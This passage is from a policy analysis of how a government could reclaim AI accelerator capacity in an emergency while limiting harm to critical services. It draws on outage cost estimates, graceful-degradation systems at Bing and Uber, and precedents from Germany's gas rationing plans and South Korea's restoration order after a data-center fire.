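Electricity planners face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on preventing power cuts. They use the *value of lost load*, which is the harm from an interruption, measured in money, divided by the amount of electricity customers did not receive. Researchers usually estimate the harm by asking customers what payment they would accept for going without power. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts the figure at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, or about £23 per kilowatt-hour,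 many times what a household pays for electricity.

The economic consultancy nevertheless suggests that planners stop quoting the value per megawatt-hour, because it can mislead. British customers mind a power cut more in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, and dividing by that larger amount lowers the winter value. The harm also varies with the type of customer, the length and timing of the cut, and whether customers had notice. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025) treats the standard value as only a starting point for long power cuts and adds ten more kinds of household cost.

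A government could calculate a similar figure for accelerators, but an average would be nearly useless. Suppose a hospital's stroke software runs on one accelerator, and losing it for an hour does $5,000 of harm. A games company uses 1,000 accelerators and loses $10,000 in the same hour. The average is about $15 per accelerator-hour, which overstates the harm to the games company by half and understates the harm to the hospital by a factor of more than 300. If the hospital then moved to a model that needed half an accelerator, its harm per accelerator-hour would double without any change for its patients, which is the same distortion as in the British winter figures.

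A more useful version would be a table showing the harm from losing each type of workload for an hour, a day or a month, with and without notice. Officials could fill in part of it from surveys and use rental prices to help with the rest, since a customer who pays $3 an hour for a chip presumably expects at least $3 of benefit. Surveys would work worst for newer tools, whose users have never had to do without them. The table would also need to measure capacity in units of a standard accelerator, because a new chip can do as much in an hour as an old one does in many.

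### What insurers counted

Insurers and the companies that advise them have produced most of the public estimates of what cloud failures cost. Their estimates for the Amazon failure of October 2025 measure different things.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated that the AWS outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The American economy produces very roughly $50 billion in 14.5 hours, the length of the disruption, so the loss was around 1% of output over that time. Two days after the outage, Parametrix had told Artemis, an insurance news service, that technology and internet services worldwide might have lost billions of dollars in downtime and missed opportunities.

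The analytics firm CyberCube estimated only what insurers would have to pay, which it put at $38 million to $581 million worldwide, a 15-fold range (Claims Journal, 2025). It thought the failure had affected more than 2,000 large organizations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Even the highest estimate averages only about $8,300 per organization if 70,000 were affected.

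Insured losses are small partly because many companies have no cover and policies often pay only after a waiting period of several hours. The worst phase of the Amazon failure lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes by Parametrix's count, so such a waiting period could exclude it completely. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* includes in its source list a headline that gives Parametrix's estimate of insured losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as $540 million to $1.08 billion.

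A company that sells insurance against cloud failures benefits when customers think failures are expensive. A company that advises insurers may want to reassure them, and CyberCube did describe the Amazon failure as well within insurers' expectations. Neither interest makes the numbers wrong, but nobody outside the insurance business seems to have produced a comparable total. Insured losses could be even less informative for a government order, because policies often exclude seizure by the authorities and insurers might pay almost nothing however much harm the order did.

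### What money totals leave out

National output barely changes when a retired patient dies, and the extra treatment before the death may even raise it. If an official values each death at $10 million, the 58 deaths per 100 hospitals in the ransomware estimate come to $580 million, about as much as Parametrix's figure for all American companies in the Amazon failure. But the result then depends heavily on the value chosen, so it is better to report deaths separately as well.

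Total output also doesn't show who bears the loss. In 2022, German output hardly fell, but prices rose so much faster than pay that real wages dropped by 4%, the largest fall since records began in 1950. Poorer households suffered more from the price rises because they spend a larger share of their income on energy and food.

Germany's response to high gas prices suggests how a government might compensate evicted customers. Moll and colleagues give the example of a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year, whose bill would have risen from €500 to €2,500 when the price went from 5 to 25 cents. The government paid it the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past use, or €1,040, however much gas it now used. The household therefore still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. A government could likewise pay cloud customers according to their past use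 and leave rental prices alone, so that customers who could manage with less capacity would still gain by giving it up. Krebs and Weber would object that prices in a crisis can rise further than the shortage justifies, because people expect them to, and that controls should hold them down. Fear of another government order could raise prices in this way if companies rented chips they did not yet need.

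Some losses do not appear in national output. If a benefits office is a month late paying 10,000 families $500 each, output hardly changes, because the payments only move money from taxpayers to claimants and arrive in the end. But a family that misses its rent in the meantime may lose its home.

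## Freeing capacity without stopping critical services

The least harmful ways to free capacity don't stop any service. An AI company can pause its research, postpone work that nobody is waiting for, or use less computation to answer live requests. How much capacity this frees depends on what the accelerators are doing now.

### Capacity by purpose

Capacity should come from research and training first, because hardly anyone outside the company is worse off in the week it is taken. Research and training also use a lot of capacity. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with an estimated less than a third going to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's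 *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group, measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Its middle estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or 6.1 million in all. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI has about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity, which implies a world total of 11.6 to 17.4 million. If all five labs gave half their capacity to research, as OpenAI did, pausing all that research would free about 3.1 million H100 equivalents, or 18 to 26% of the world's AI capacity. All five labs belong to American companies, so the share of American capacity freed would probably be higher.

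This figure is rough because the estimate for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, and there seems to be no public split between research and inference for Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. The numbers also go out of date quickly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on computing in the whole first half of the year.

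Epoch AI found that only a small part of research capacity goes to the final training runs of new models, so most of it presumably goes to experiments. An operator can stop those one by one, and the freed chips should suit defenders who want to run many copies of a finished model. Some research is worth sparing, such as work on the defensive model itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and the cloud company that receives the order may not be able to tell a customer's research from its service to users. If the cloud company cut an AI company's capacity by a third, the AI company would decide what to drop, and it might protect the research its future depends on and slow down service to its users instead. An order that specified the purpose as well as the amount would reduce this risk.

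Public figures on uses other than research cover revenue rather than computing capacity. The investment firm InterCapital reports that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while most of OpenAI's comes from consumers. Revenue is a weak guide to capacity because users of free chatbots take up chips without paying.

| Purpose | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 and most of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026 | The share at other companies |
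| Consumer use | Most of OpenAI's revenue | The capacity that paying and free users occupy |
| Ordinary business use | About 85% of Anthropic's revenue | The capacity these businesses occupy, and which of them supply critical services |
| Critical services | Nothing | Any figure at all |

The five labs probably use less than half of the world's AI capacity, so even complete figures for them would leave out most of it. These gaps in the data matter little if a government needs only a small share of the country's accelerators, such as a tenth, because it could probably get them from research alone without knowing what share serves hospitals. If it needed half, it would have to take chips from live services, and nobody has counted the users of those services.

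### What prices reveal about who can wait

AI companies sell the same model at different speeds. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic charged half the standard price for batch requests, where customers agreed to wait up to 24 hours for a response. OpenAI also charged more than the standard price for a priority tier with faster, steadier responses.

A customer who chooses the batch tier has accepted a delay in exchange for a lower price, which is better evidence that the work can wait than an answer on a questionnaire. The company also knows the tier of every request, so it could act on that information within minutes.

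Pausing batch work only delays it, however, so the capacity it frees is temporary. Suppose a company uses 200 of its 1,000 accelerators for batch requests due within 24 hours. Giving up those 200 for 12 hours leaves 2,400 accelerator-hours of work unfinished. To clear that backlog in the next 12 hours while keeping up with new batch requests, the company needs 400 accelerators. In an emergency lasting weeks, it would have to cancel the batch work or take accelerators from something else.

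An operator can infer almost nothing from a customer's use of the standard tier, because it is the default. Use of the priority tier suggests that delay loses the customer money, but not how much harm the delay does. Suppose an advertising company loses $20 for each hour it goes without an accelerator, because slow answers make it lose auctions for ad space. It would pay up to $20 an hour to keep the chip. A crisis line run by volunteers can afford $4, although losing its chip for an hour would do $500 of harm to its callers. If the operator kept whoever paid most, the crisis line would lose its chip first. What customers will pay depends on how much money they have and how much of the harm falls on them, and most of the harm from a failed crisis line falls on its callers.

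Prices help identify workloads that can be removed early. It is reasonable to delay jobs whose owners chose the batch tier, after checking for the few with deadlines that affect someone's safety. Payment for priority is a much weaker reason to protect a job. If a government announced that it would spare the priority tier, every customer who could afford to would switch to it, and the choice of tier would no longer indicate even how much a delay would hurt the customer.

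### Running a service in a poorer form

After stopping research and batch work, an operator can still free some capacity from live services without shutting them down. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this with its search engine Bing when traffic exceeds what the data centers can serve at full quality.

Bing consists of many services that call one another, including several large AI models. Each service reports how heavily loaded it is. Every two minutes HiLO, the control system, combines the reports and chooses one of six states for ordinary web search, from L0, which is full quality, to L5. Each state fixes in advance how much every service cuts back. For years the services cut back on their own, but the results were unpredictable. In one incident, a surge of less than ten minutes overloaded a model that several services shared. The model's own safeguards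 kept it running, but the services that used it went on sending requests and errors spread. The share of searches that gave the same results when repeated fell from its normal level of about 90% to about 63%, and took over four hours to recover.

The researchers give figures for one of Bing's ranking models, which helps set the order of search results. In each state, Bing sends the model fewer versions of the user's query and fewer documents to rank.

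| State | Calls to the ranking model | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3% fewer | Minimal |
| L2 | 7% fewer | Minimal |
| L3 | 13% fewer | Minimal |
| L4 | 22% fewer | Moderate |
| L5 | 29% fewer | Moderate |

A minimal loss is under 0.1 points on Microsoft's relevance score, and a moderate one is 0.1 to 0.25. Skipping the model completely lowers the score by far more than 0.5 points. This is in effect a small harm curve for a working AI model, in which users lose almost nothing when the first 13% of calls are cut and a great deal when the last ones are.

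In L4 and L5, Microsoft also plans to run the model with fewer of its layers. In tests this shortened each call by up to 12%, but the company had not yet put it into use. If it also cut computation by 12%, L5 would free about 38% of the model's capacity (1 − 0.71 × 0.88 ≈ 0.38).

The relevance score leaves out some of the harm. Even in L1, the mildest state, Bing showed very fresh content about 11% less often by one measure, and people on phones reworded their searches 3.5% more often. During an emergency, many people would search for news from the last hour, so L1 might harm them more than the score shows.

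HiLO's longest reported test came when Microsoft took a large American data center offline for more than 30 hours of planned maintenance and sent its traffic to two others. Search stayed available, and its relevance fell by at most 0.38 points. But one of the two had too few GPUs for a demanding model and moved back and forth between states for hours until Microsoft supplied more. Microsoft would struggle to do that if the government had just taken the spare GPUs.

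Most of the evidence covers shorter periods. The nine traffic surges that HiLO handled in January 2026 lasted between 10 minutes and 3 hours. A shortage of model capacity reduced Bing's quality every day for more than two weeks, but the main indicators looked normal enough to hide the decline. An official who watched only similar indicators during a long emergency might conclude that the order was doing no harm.

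Microsoft used HiLO to serve more people with the same chips. To release chips instead, an operator has to pack the remaining requests onto fewer of them and unload the model from the rest. Suppose a company runs ten copies of a model, each spread over eight chips. With 29% fewer requests it needs 7.1 copies, so it has to keep eight copies and can release the chips from two, or 20% of the total. The difference between the cut in requests and the share of chips freed shrinks as the number of copies grows.

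Preparation is the main obstacle. Designing the states often took teams weeks to months of joint work, and one service with over 90,000 subtasks took three months to analyze. Microsoft then tested each state on a small fraction of real users before adopting it. A company that started after receiving an order would have to guess what its users were losing. It could still copy the simplest method, which Microsoft uses for Copilot Search, an AI-based part of Bing. HiLO first moves the feature's tab to a less prominent place, then removes optional extras, and finally hides the tab, so that fewer people start requests.

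Applying the same percentages to a hospital would be risky. If a smaller model misses a clot, the error may not be caught in time to help the patient, whereas someone who gets a poor search result can search again. Degradation is therefore safest in consumer and ordinary business services, and hospitals should test their own reduced versions before anyone relies on them.

### Switching off the less important parts

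Microsoft could design Bing's states because it controls both the search engine and the data centers. A cloud company usually cannot see what its customers' programs are for. Agrawal and Abdu Jyothi (2025), in *Cooperative Graceful Degradation In Containerized Clouds*, propose that customers label the parts of their programs by importance. Cloud programs often run in containers, each holding one part of the program. In the proposed system, Phoenix, the customer tags each container, from C1 for essential parts to, for example, C5 for parts that are merely good to have. When capacity runs short, Phoenix works out which containers to keep running.

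Suppose a cloud with 12 units of capacity loses five of them. A clinic pays $2 per unit to host its website there, and an online shop pays $3.

| Application | Part | Tag | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Front page | C1 | 1 |
| Clinic | Booking | C1 | 2 |
| Clinic | Chat | C5 | 2 |
| Shop | Front page | C1 | 2 |
| Shop | Checkout | C1 | 2 |
| Shop | Recommendations | C4 | 3 |

The planner works as follows.

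1. It ranks the parts within each application. It starts with the front page, because users reach everything else through it, and then follows the tags. The clinic's list is front page, booking, chat. The shop's is front page, checkout, recommendations.
2. It merges the lists by a rule that the cloud company chooses, adding one part at a time. One such rule is price per unit. The shop pays more, so the planner keeps adding the shop's parts until all three are in. They use all seven remaining units, and the clinic's website goes down.
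3. If the company chooses fairness instead, each application has a fair share of 3.5 units. At each turn the planner adds the part that brings its application closest to that share. It adds the shop's front page and checkout, then the clinic's front page and booking. These also use seven units, and only chat and recommendations go off.
4. A second program assigns the chosen parts to the servers that still work, and moves smaller parts around if there is no single gap large enough.

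Under the price rule, the shop can still recommend shoes while the clinic's patients cannot book appointments. The tags do not prevent this, because they can be used to compare parts only within one application. A government would need its own rule for comparing the clinic with the shop.

Agrawal and Abdu Jyothi tested Phoenix on a small cluster of 200 processor cores running five copies of two applications, a document editor and a hotel booking system. When they cut capacity to about 40%, Phoenix kept the essential function of all five copies running, while the standard software did so for two. Recovery took under four minutes. In a simulation with 100,000 servers, the planner took less than ten seconds to work out what to switch off, so this step is unlikely to delay an emergency order.

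Getting honest and accurate tags would be harder. Phoenix treats an untagged container as essential, so a customer who tags nothing gets the best protection. The fairness rule limits this advantage because each customer still has a fair share. Tags based on how often a part runs could also mislead. In the most popular application in a large set of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, 3% of the parts could serve more than 80% of requests, but a part that rarely runs, such as one that handles emergency cancellations, may still be essential.

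Phoenix also works only with programs that keep no data of their own. Many AI models meet that condition, but an AI company often serves thousands of customers from the same copies of a model, so the same container may handle requests from both a hospital and a game. Switching off the container would cut off both. The operator would instead need to tag requests, which HiLO allows, and turn away the game's requests until it could close some copies.

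### Saving power by slowing AI jobs

An operator has used tags to slow down work on AI chips in one field trial. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, and tested whether AI companies could help the electricity grid on hot evenings. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software they used. They gave each job one of four tags. The strictest allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed the job to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of its speed, averaged over three to six hours. The software then paused jobs, gave them fewer chips or limited the chips' power. It twice cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, and every job stayed within its limit.

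These figures measure the power saved, which doesn't show how much capacity was freed. A GPU running at reduced power still holds its job, so a defender cannot use it. Pausing a job frees its chips, but idle chips still draw some power. If an idle chip draws a fifth of what a busy one does, an operator has to pause jobs on 31% of the chips to save 25% of the power. A 25% saving could therefore mean that nearly a third of the chips are free or that none are. In one of the two events, the software used only pausing and smaller allocations, so it must have freed some chips, but the researchers reported how much power it saved, not how many chips it freed.

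The tags allow a rough estimate of how much capacity the operator could free. In one of the trial's four mixes of jobs, 20 of 32 groups of GPUs ran jobs that could lose half their speed, six ran jobs that could lose a quarter, and six ran jobs that could not lose any. If a job's speed falls in proportion to the chips it loses, the operator could take the equivalent of 11.5 groups (10 + 1.5), or 36% of the cluster. The same calculation for the other three mixes gives 25%, 35% and 38%.

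That is a generous estimate for a commercial data center. Training and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) made up most of the work in all but one of the mixes. The researchers chose the tags with industry partners, so no paying customer had to accept a slowdown. They did not touch real-time inference. They also had time to prepare, since such peak events come with 24 hours' notice, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media.

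*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial without advance notice, in which a cluster of 96 newer GPUs in London cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a signal. The cluster, which ran training, fine-tuning and batch inference, also held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed. In a separate American test, the team moved 10% of live inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois, which requires spare chips in Illinois. The trials are good evidence that an operator who has already tagged its jobs can slow the flexible ones in under a minute. They are weak evidence about live services and no evidence about cuts lasting weeks.

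### Uber's tiers and hidden dependencies

Uber is one of the few companies that have published a full account of how much of their computing they could do without. In *Uber's Failover Architecture*, Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues explain that the company used to keep enough processors in each of two regions to serve all its ride and delivery customers worldwide. It sorted about 6,000 services into tiers by their importance to the business.

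| Tier | Share of 4.2 million cores | When a region fails at a busy time |
|---|---|---|
| Two top tiers, such as matching riders and drivers | 77% | Keep running and expand |
| Third tier, other business-critical services | 10% | Move to other machines without stopping |
| Three lowest tiers, such as internal tools | 7% | Stop, then return within an hour |
| Test and trial versions | 6% | Stop until the emergency is over |

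Uber could therefore stop about 13% of its cores, and more than half of that came back within an hour. The shares of cores include the reserve that every service held in case a region failed, so they overstate how much computing the top tiers did at any moment. Still, Uber had a strong financial reason to look for services it could stop, and it found that they were a small part of the total.

Even those were not safe to stop at first. Uber's services send one another about 62 trillion requests in a week, and about half go from a more important tier to a less important one. Many of these requests can fail without harm, but others are *fail-close*, meaning that the service that sent the request fails too. For example, a program that calculates fares might check a minor service for a rider's discount. If it returns an error when it gets no answer, nobody can book a ride, but the ride can go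 ahead if the program instead assumes there is no discount. Uber's engineers found 4,155 unsafe dependencies of this kind, 3,041 by watching live traffic and 1,114 by analyzing code.

Uber had these hidden dependencies even though it owned all the programs and could read all their code. Its teams rewrote programs to keep running when another service didn't respond, redesigned some services and moved about 200 others to a higher tier. A central group of about 50 engineers led the work, and the rollout took two years. Officials could not do this during an emergency, and when dependencies cross companies, nobody would have access to all the code. Officials could at least use Uber's testing method before removing a "non-critical" service. Uber's engineers gradually blocked traffic to the lower tiers, up to 100%, and watched what failed. These drills still revealed unexpected problems, including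 slower responses from drivers at certain airports.

Uber's preparation worked when it moved one region's traffic to the other for about 17 hours on January 26, 2026. Replacement capacity was ready in about eight minutes, and core trips in its 100 largest cities stayed 99.97% available, the same as before. Uber got much of that capacity by evicting data analysis and machine-learning training jobs from separate machines, as a government might evict research from accelerators. Bansal and colleagues write that the harm to the evicted jobs deserves more study, and that in hindsight they would try to avoid displacing them.

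### From ordinary processors to accelerators

Uber's system automatically excludes services that need GPUs, and Phoenix's tests used ordinary processors, so both are only indirect evidence about AI chips. Uber's processors were only about 20% busy before the change. By letting less important services run in the idle reserve, the company gave up more than a million cores without permanently stopping anything. AI chips probably have far less idle capacity. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Risvik and colleagues describe the GPU shortage as persistent.

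Accelerators are also harder to share than ordinary processors, on which many small programs can take turns as long as they all fit in memory. Uber's engineers calculated how far they could overbook a machine by dividing the memory available per core by the memory a typical service needed per core, then multiplying by a safety factor of 0.75/0.9. With 8 gigabytes available and 4 needed, the limit was about 1.67 times the machine's normal load. A large AI model may fill the memory of every chip it runs on. The ratio is then 1, so the limit is 0.83 and there is no room for a second model. To switch models, the operator has to unload one and load another, and the chip can't handle requests until that is done.

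A large AI company could probably give up a quarter of its chips with less disruption than Uber would have suffered from losing a quarter of its busy processors. Uber could stop only 13% of its cores, but OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research in 2025, and live services are less likely to depend on research jobs than on discount checks. But a small medical software firm that rents only the GPUs its hospitals need has no research to pause and little spare capacity, so an order to give up even a tenth of its chips could slow down a service that doctors are using.

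## Ranking the critical services that remain

An AI company that has paused its research, postponed its batch work and moved ordinary customers to smaller models may still have freed too little capacity. It must then take accelerators from critical services, and someone must choose whether to take them first from, for example, the program that reads stroke scans or the one that screens card payments.

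Six facts about each workload bear on the choice: how many lives its loss would endanger, how soon harm would begin, how well and how long the fallback would work, what restarting would cost, which other services would suffer, and how many accelerators the workload uses. The first five determine the harm, and the sixth is what the defenders gain. For a workload removed for a time *T*, they combine into a single ratio:

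*r*(*T*) = [*H*(*T*) + *R* + *S*(*T*)] / *c*

Here *H*(*T*) is the harm to the people the service serves, *R* is the cost of restarting the service, *S*(*T*) is the harm to other services, and *c* is the number of accelerators freed. The lives at risk affect how large *H* is, the time to harm is when *H* begins to rise, and the fallback affects how steeply it rises. The official removes the workload with the lowest ratio first and works upward until the defenders have enough accelerators.

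Harm per accelerator is the right measure. Suppose a plan takes an accelerator whose loss does $3,000 of harm and spares one whose loss does $1,000. Swapping them frees the same capacity and avoids $2,000 of harm. The official can keep making such swaps until the loss of each accelerator taken does less harm than the loss of any spared, which is the same as ranking services by harm per accelerator and taking from the lowest first.

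### Eight workloads over an hour, a day and a week

The table applies the ratio to eight workloads in an invented region that together use 1,000 accelerators. Each dollar figure is the total harm per accelerator if the workload stops for the whole period, with each death valued at $10 million. The number in parentheses is the rank, and the workload ranked 1 loses its capacity last.

| Workload | Accelerators | One hour | One day | One week |
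|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke-scan reading | 20 | $5,000 (1) | $100,000 (1) | $300,000 (1) |
| Emergency-call transcription | 50 | $2,000 (2) | $20,000 (4) | $40,000 (6) |
| Fraud scoring | 100 | $500 (3) | $30,000 (3) | $120,000 (3) |
| A bank's own cyber defense | 200 | $200 (4) | $10,000 (5) | $200,000 (2) |
| Warehouse routing | 100 | $100 (5) | $40,000 (2) | $100,000 (4) |
| Loan decisions | 50 | $20 (6) | $2,000 (7) | $20,000 (7) |
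| Clinical notes | 380 | $10 (7) | $3,000 (6) | $10,000 (8) |
| Benefit claims | 100 | $0 (8) | $1,000 (8) | $80,000 (5) |

Stroke-scan reading stays at the top because it protects lives with very few chips. Emergency-call transcription falls from second to sixth because a call center can bring in extra typists by the next shift. Warehouse routing becomes very important when the morning's plan runs out, and stays so until the company finds dispatchers. The bank will probably survive an hour without its cyber defense, but an intruder may get into the payment system within a week. Benefit claims rise from last to fifth because late payments start to do harm when the rent is due.

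Suppose the government needs 300 of the 1,000 accelerators for a week, and that the harm from cutting each workload is proportional to the number of accelerators it loses. Using the weekly ranking, the government would take all 300 from clinical notes and cause $3 million of harm. If it used the one-hour ranking instead, it would take 100 from benefit claims and 200 from clinical notes, and cause $10 million of harm.

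Ranking by total harm instead of harm per accelerator would also be a mistake. Losing emergency-call transcription for a day does $1 million of harm and losing clinical notes does $1.14 million, so an official who looked only at totals would remove transcription first. But clinical notes use more than seven times as many accelerators, so removing them does much less harm per accelerator. Freeing 300 accelerators for a day would do $1.5 million of harm if the official ranked services by total harm, compared with $650,000 if the official ranked them by harm per accelerator.

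Nobody knows at the start of an emergency how long it will last, so the official could begin with the one-hour order and revise it at fixed times. In the example, benefit claims would give up their accelerators on the first day and get them back on the second, when clinical notes would give up another 100. The benefits office would lose a day's work, which does $100,000 of harm, and the exchange would add some restarting costs.

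Real estimates would be much rougher than the figures in the table. In the one-day column, stroke-scan reading is a hundred times as valuable per accelerator as benefit claims, so a threefold error in both figures would not change their order. Warehouse routing, fraud scoring and emergency-call transcription are within a factor of two of one another, so their order could easily be wrong. Sorting workloads into a few broad bands, and using other considerations such as fairness within each band, would be more honest than an exact ranking.

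### Where the ratio misleads

The ratio assumes that the official can take any number of accelerators from a workload, but a large model may need all of its chips or none. Suppose the defenders need 200 accelerators for a day and each workload must stop completely or not at all. Following the ranking, the official removes benefit claims and loan decisions, which frees 150, and then has to remove clinical notes as well. This frees 530 in total and does $1.34 million of harm. Removing clinical notes alone would have freed 380 and done $1.14 million of harm. After the last removal, the official can reduce the excess harm by giving back whatever the defenders do not need. Even without this step, the harm from following the ranking exceeds the least possible harm by no more than the harm of the last workload removed.

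Links between services make the ranking harder. A bank's fraud scoring may fall back on the card network's own checks. If both use accelerators, removing either one appears to do little harm while the other is running, but once the official removes one, the other's ratio may be many times higher. A removal can also lower another workload's ratio. If the removed workload was supplying data to a second one, the second may now be using accelerators to no benefit, and the official can either take those too or restore the first. The official therefore has to recalculate the remaining ratios after each removal, which is only possible if the inventory records the links.

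The ratio also does not account for fairness. Stroke software may need one accelerator at a rural hospital that sees one stroke a day and one at a city hospital that sees ten. The rural hospital would always lose its accelerator first, although its patients live farther from any alternative. A government might therefore guarantee each district a minimum and use the ratio to estimate how much extra harm this would cause overall.

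Many people would also object to comparing deaths with late parcels. In the one-day column, warehouse routing ranks above emergency-call transcription, even though most of the harm from losing transcription comes from deaths. An official could make it a rule to take capacity from life-protecting workloads last. This would add little cost in the example, because stroke-scan reading and emergency-call transcription together use only 7% of the capacity. The rule would change nothing unless the government took more than 730 of the 1,000 accelerators. Beyond that point, sparing transcription for a day would mean taking 50 accelerators from fraud scoring instead, at an extra cost of $500,000. The rule would become expensive if hospitals persuaded the official that clinical notes also protect life.

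### Microsoft's list for new capacity

In March 2020, as people in many countries began working from home, Microsoft announced what it would prioritise if Azure, its cloud business, ran short of capacity in any region. It listed first responders, health and emergency management services, critical government infrastructure, and the core functions of Teams, its own meeting software. CRN's *Microsoft Giving Priority On Azure Capacity To Coronavirus Response Effort* quotes the company as applying these criteria to "new cloud capacity". Microsoft was therefore choosing who could expand, without taking capacity from customers who already had it. ITPro's *Microsoft prioritises extra Azure capacity for 'key customers'* noted that it was unclear what other customers could expect.

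Microsoft later reported that it had limited free offers and set quotas for new subscriptions, though customers could ask for more. It also made Teams check less often whether users were online, and lowered video resolution. In seven regions, customers' success rate in starting some kinds of resources fell below the usual 99.99%, but Microsoft reported no significant disruptions.

According to Microsoft, an engineering manager compiled a more detailed list than the public one, naming customers around the world that provided life and safety services and the Azure services each of them used. The list also included banks that processed loans for small businesses and energy companies that powered hospitals. Microsoft then approved these customers' requests for capacity automatically and monitored their services on a dashboard day and night. It also moved Xbox games out of busy data centers in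 Britain and Asia.

Microsoft's account is good evidence that a cloud company can identify critical customers within weeks, although it is self-reported. It is weak evidence about eviction, because Microsoft had spare servers in warehouses and could add more, so a customer who ranked low had to wait or use another region. An order to take accelerators would stop services that were already running, so a mistake in the list would do much more harm. Approval also seems to have depended on who the customer was rather than what the capacity was for.

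### Germany's criteria for cutting off gas

In 2022 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had to prepare to decide which factories would lose their gas if supplies from Russia stopped, a decision much closer to taking computing capacity from critical services. Its *Lastverteilung Gas* (2022) gives six criteria: the urgency of the measure, the size of the plant and its gas use, the notice it needs to shut down in an orderly way, the expected economic damage, how much restarting would cost and how long it would take, and the plant's importance for supplying the public.

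These overlap heavily with the six facts in the ratio, but they leave out lives at risk and the fallback. Lives at risk are left out because the regulator dealt with them separately, by promising to avoid any cut that directly endangered health. The fallback is left out because customers who could switch to another fuel would have to do so first. The regulator also treated a plant's large size as a reason to cut it, since one order to a large plant saves as much gas as many orders to small ones. Size alone makes no difference in the ratio, but an official with an hour to act might still prefer one order to a company with 380 accelerators over ten orders to smaller ones, even if it did slightly more harm.

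The regulator refused to give the criteria fixed weights or to publish a fixed order of shutdown, because the right choice would depend on the weather, the gas in storage and the location of the shortage. In its tentative sequence, customers without legal protection would lose gas before protected ones such as households and hospitals, and power stations essential to the electricity system would lose it last. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, has a fixed order for gas shortages that gives "human needs" customers priority over power stations. The two regulators thus disagree about whether households' gas or the shared electricity supply matters more, and the answer probably depends on how many homes could be heated without electricity.

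According to the German plan, if the emergency had come within weeks, the regulator would have lacked good data and could only have cut everyone in a sector by the same percentage. In the invented region, taking 30% of the accelerators from each of the eight workloads for a day would do about $4 million of harm, six times as much as taking the same number in the ranked order. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of ranking, because the first accelerators taken from any workload usually matter less than the last. Exempting only stroke-scan reading and emergency-call transcription from the equal cut would reduce the harm to $3.3 million and protect the people in most immediate danger.

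A year later, the 2,500 largest gas users had registered on an online platform and kept their data there current, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bundeslastverteilung in der Praxis* (2023). The regulator could send each of them an individual order, based on factors such as whether the company's customers could replace its products and its place in supply chains. About 40,000 metered customers in all would face percentage cuts from their previous week's use, except where cuts would endanger life or damage industrial plants. The regulator still could not take full account of supply chains, because it lacked information about what happened inside companies that make many products.

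Two details of the regulator's plan would carry over well to computing. The regulator planned to release stored gas first, which could give customers 72 hours or more to prepare. Accelerator-hours cannot be stored, but pausing research could give officials similar time to finish the ranking, because the defenders could use the freed accelerators in the meantime. Clean Energy Wire's *German grid regulator to take into account company saving efforts* reports that the regulator also decided to give companies credit for gas they had already saved. Without that credit, an equal percentage cut would hurt those companies most. A hospital that had already moved to a smaller model would have the same objection to an equal cut in accelerators.

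Germany got through the winter without using the criteria, so they remain a plan. They show what information a well-prepared regulator thought it needed, and how much of that information it lacked in the first months.

### South Korea's order of restoration

South Korea used a ranking to restore services rather than remove them. On September 26, 2025, a fire at a government data center in Daejeon stopped hundreds of public services. The government had already sorted its systems into four grades by importance and impact, according to The Asia Business Daily. By about October 11, engineers had restored 30 of the 40 Grade 1 systems and 32 of the 68 Grade 2 systems.

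The grades clearly made a difference, but a quarter of the most important systems were still down two weeks after the fire, partly because the fire had destroyed one computer room. The first count of systems in that room included 12 from Grade 1 and 58 from Grade 2, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CDSCH*. Engineers had to rebuild those in another city, and meanwhile they restored whatever else they could. On one day, websites for the agricultural and economic censuses came back while the number of working Grade 1 systems stayed at 22, The Asia Business Daily reported.

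That was not necessarily a mistake, because keeping a census website offline does not help a core system if the website uses nothing that system still needs. Similarly, an official who takes accelerators may find that the lowest-ranked workload runs on chips the defenders cannot use, and then have to take chips from a higher-ranked one. A ranking therefore needs a second column that records whether the defenders could use the capacity each workload would free.

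Because of the fire, staff had shut down equipment without the normal procedures, so restarting it took longer than usual, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*. An operator who has even half an hour to close services properly could avoid much of this delay.

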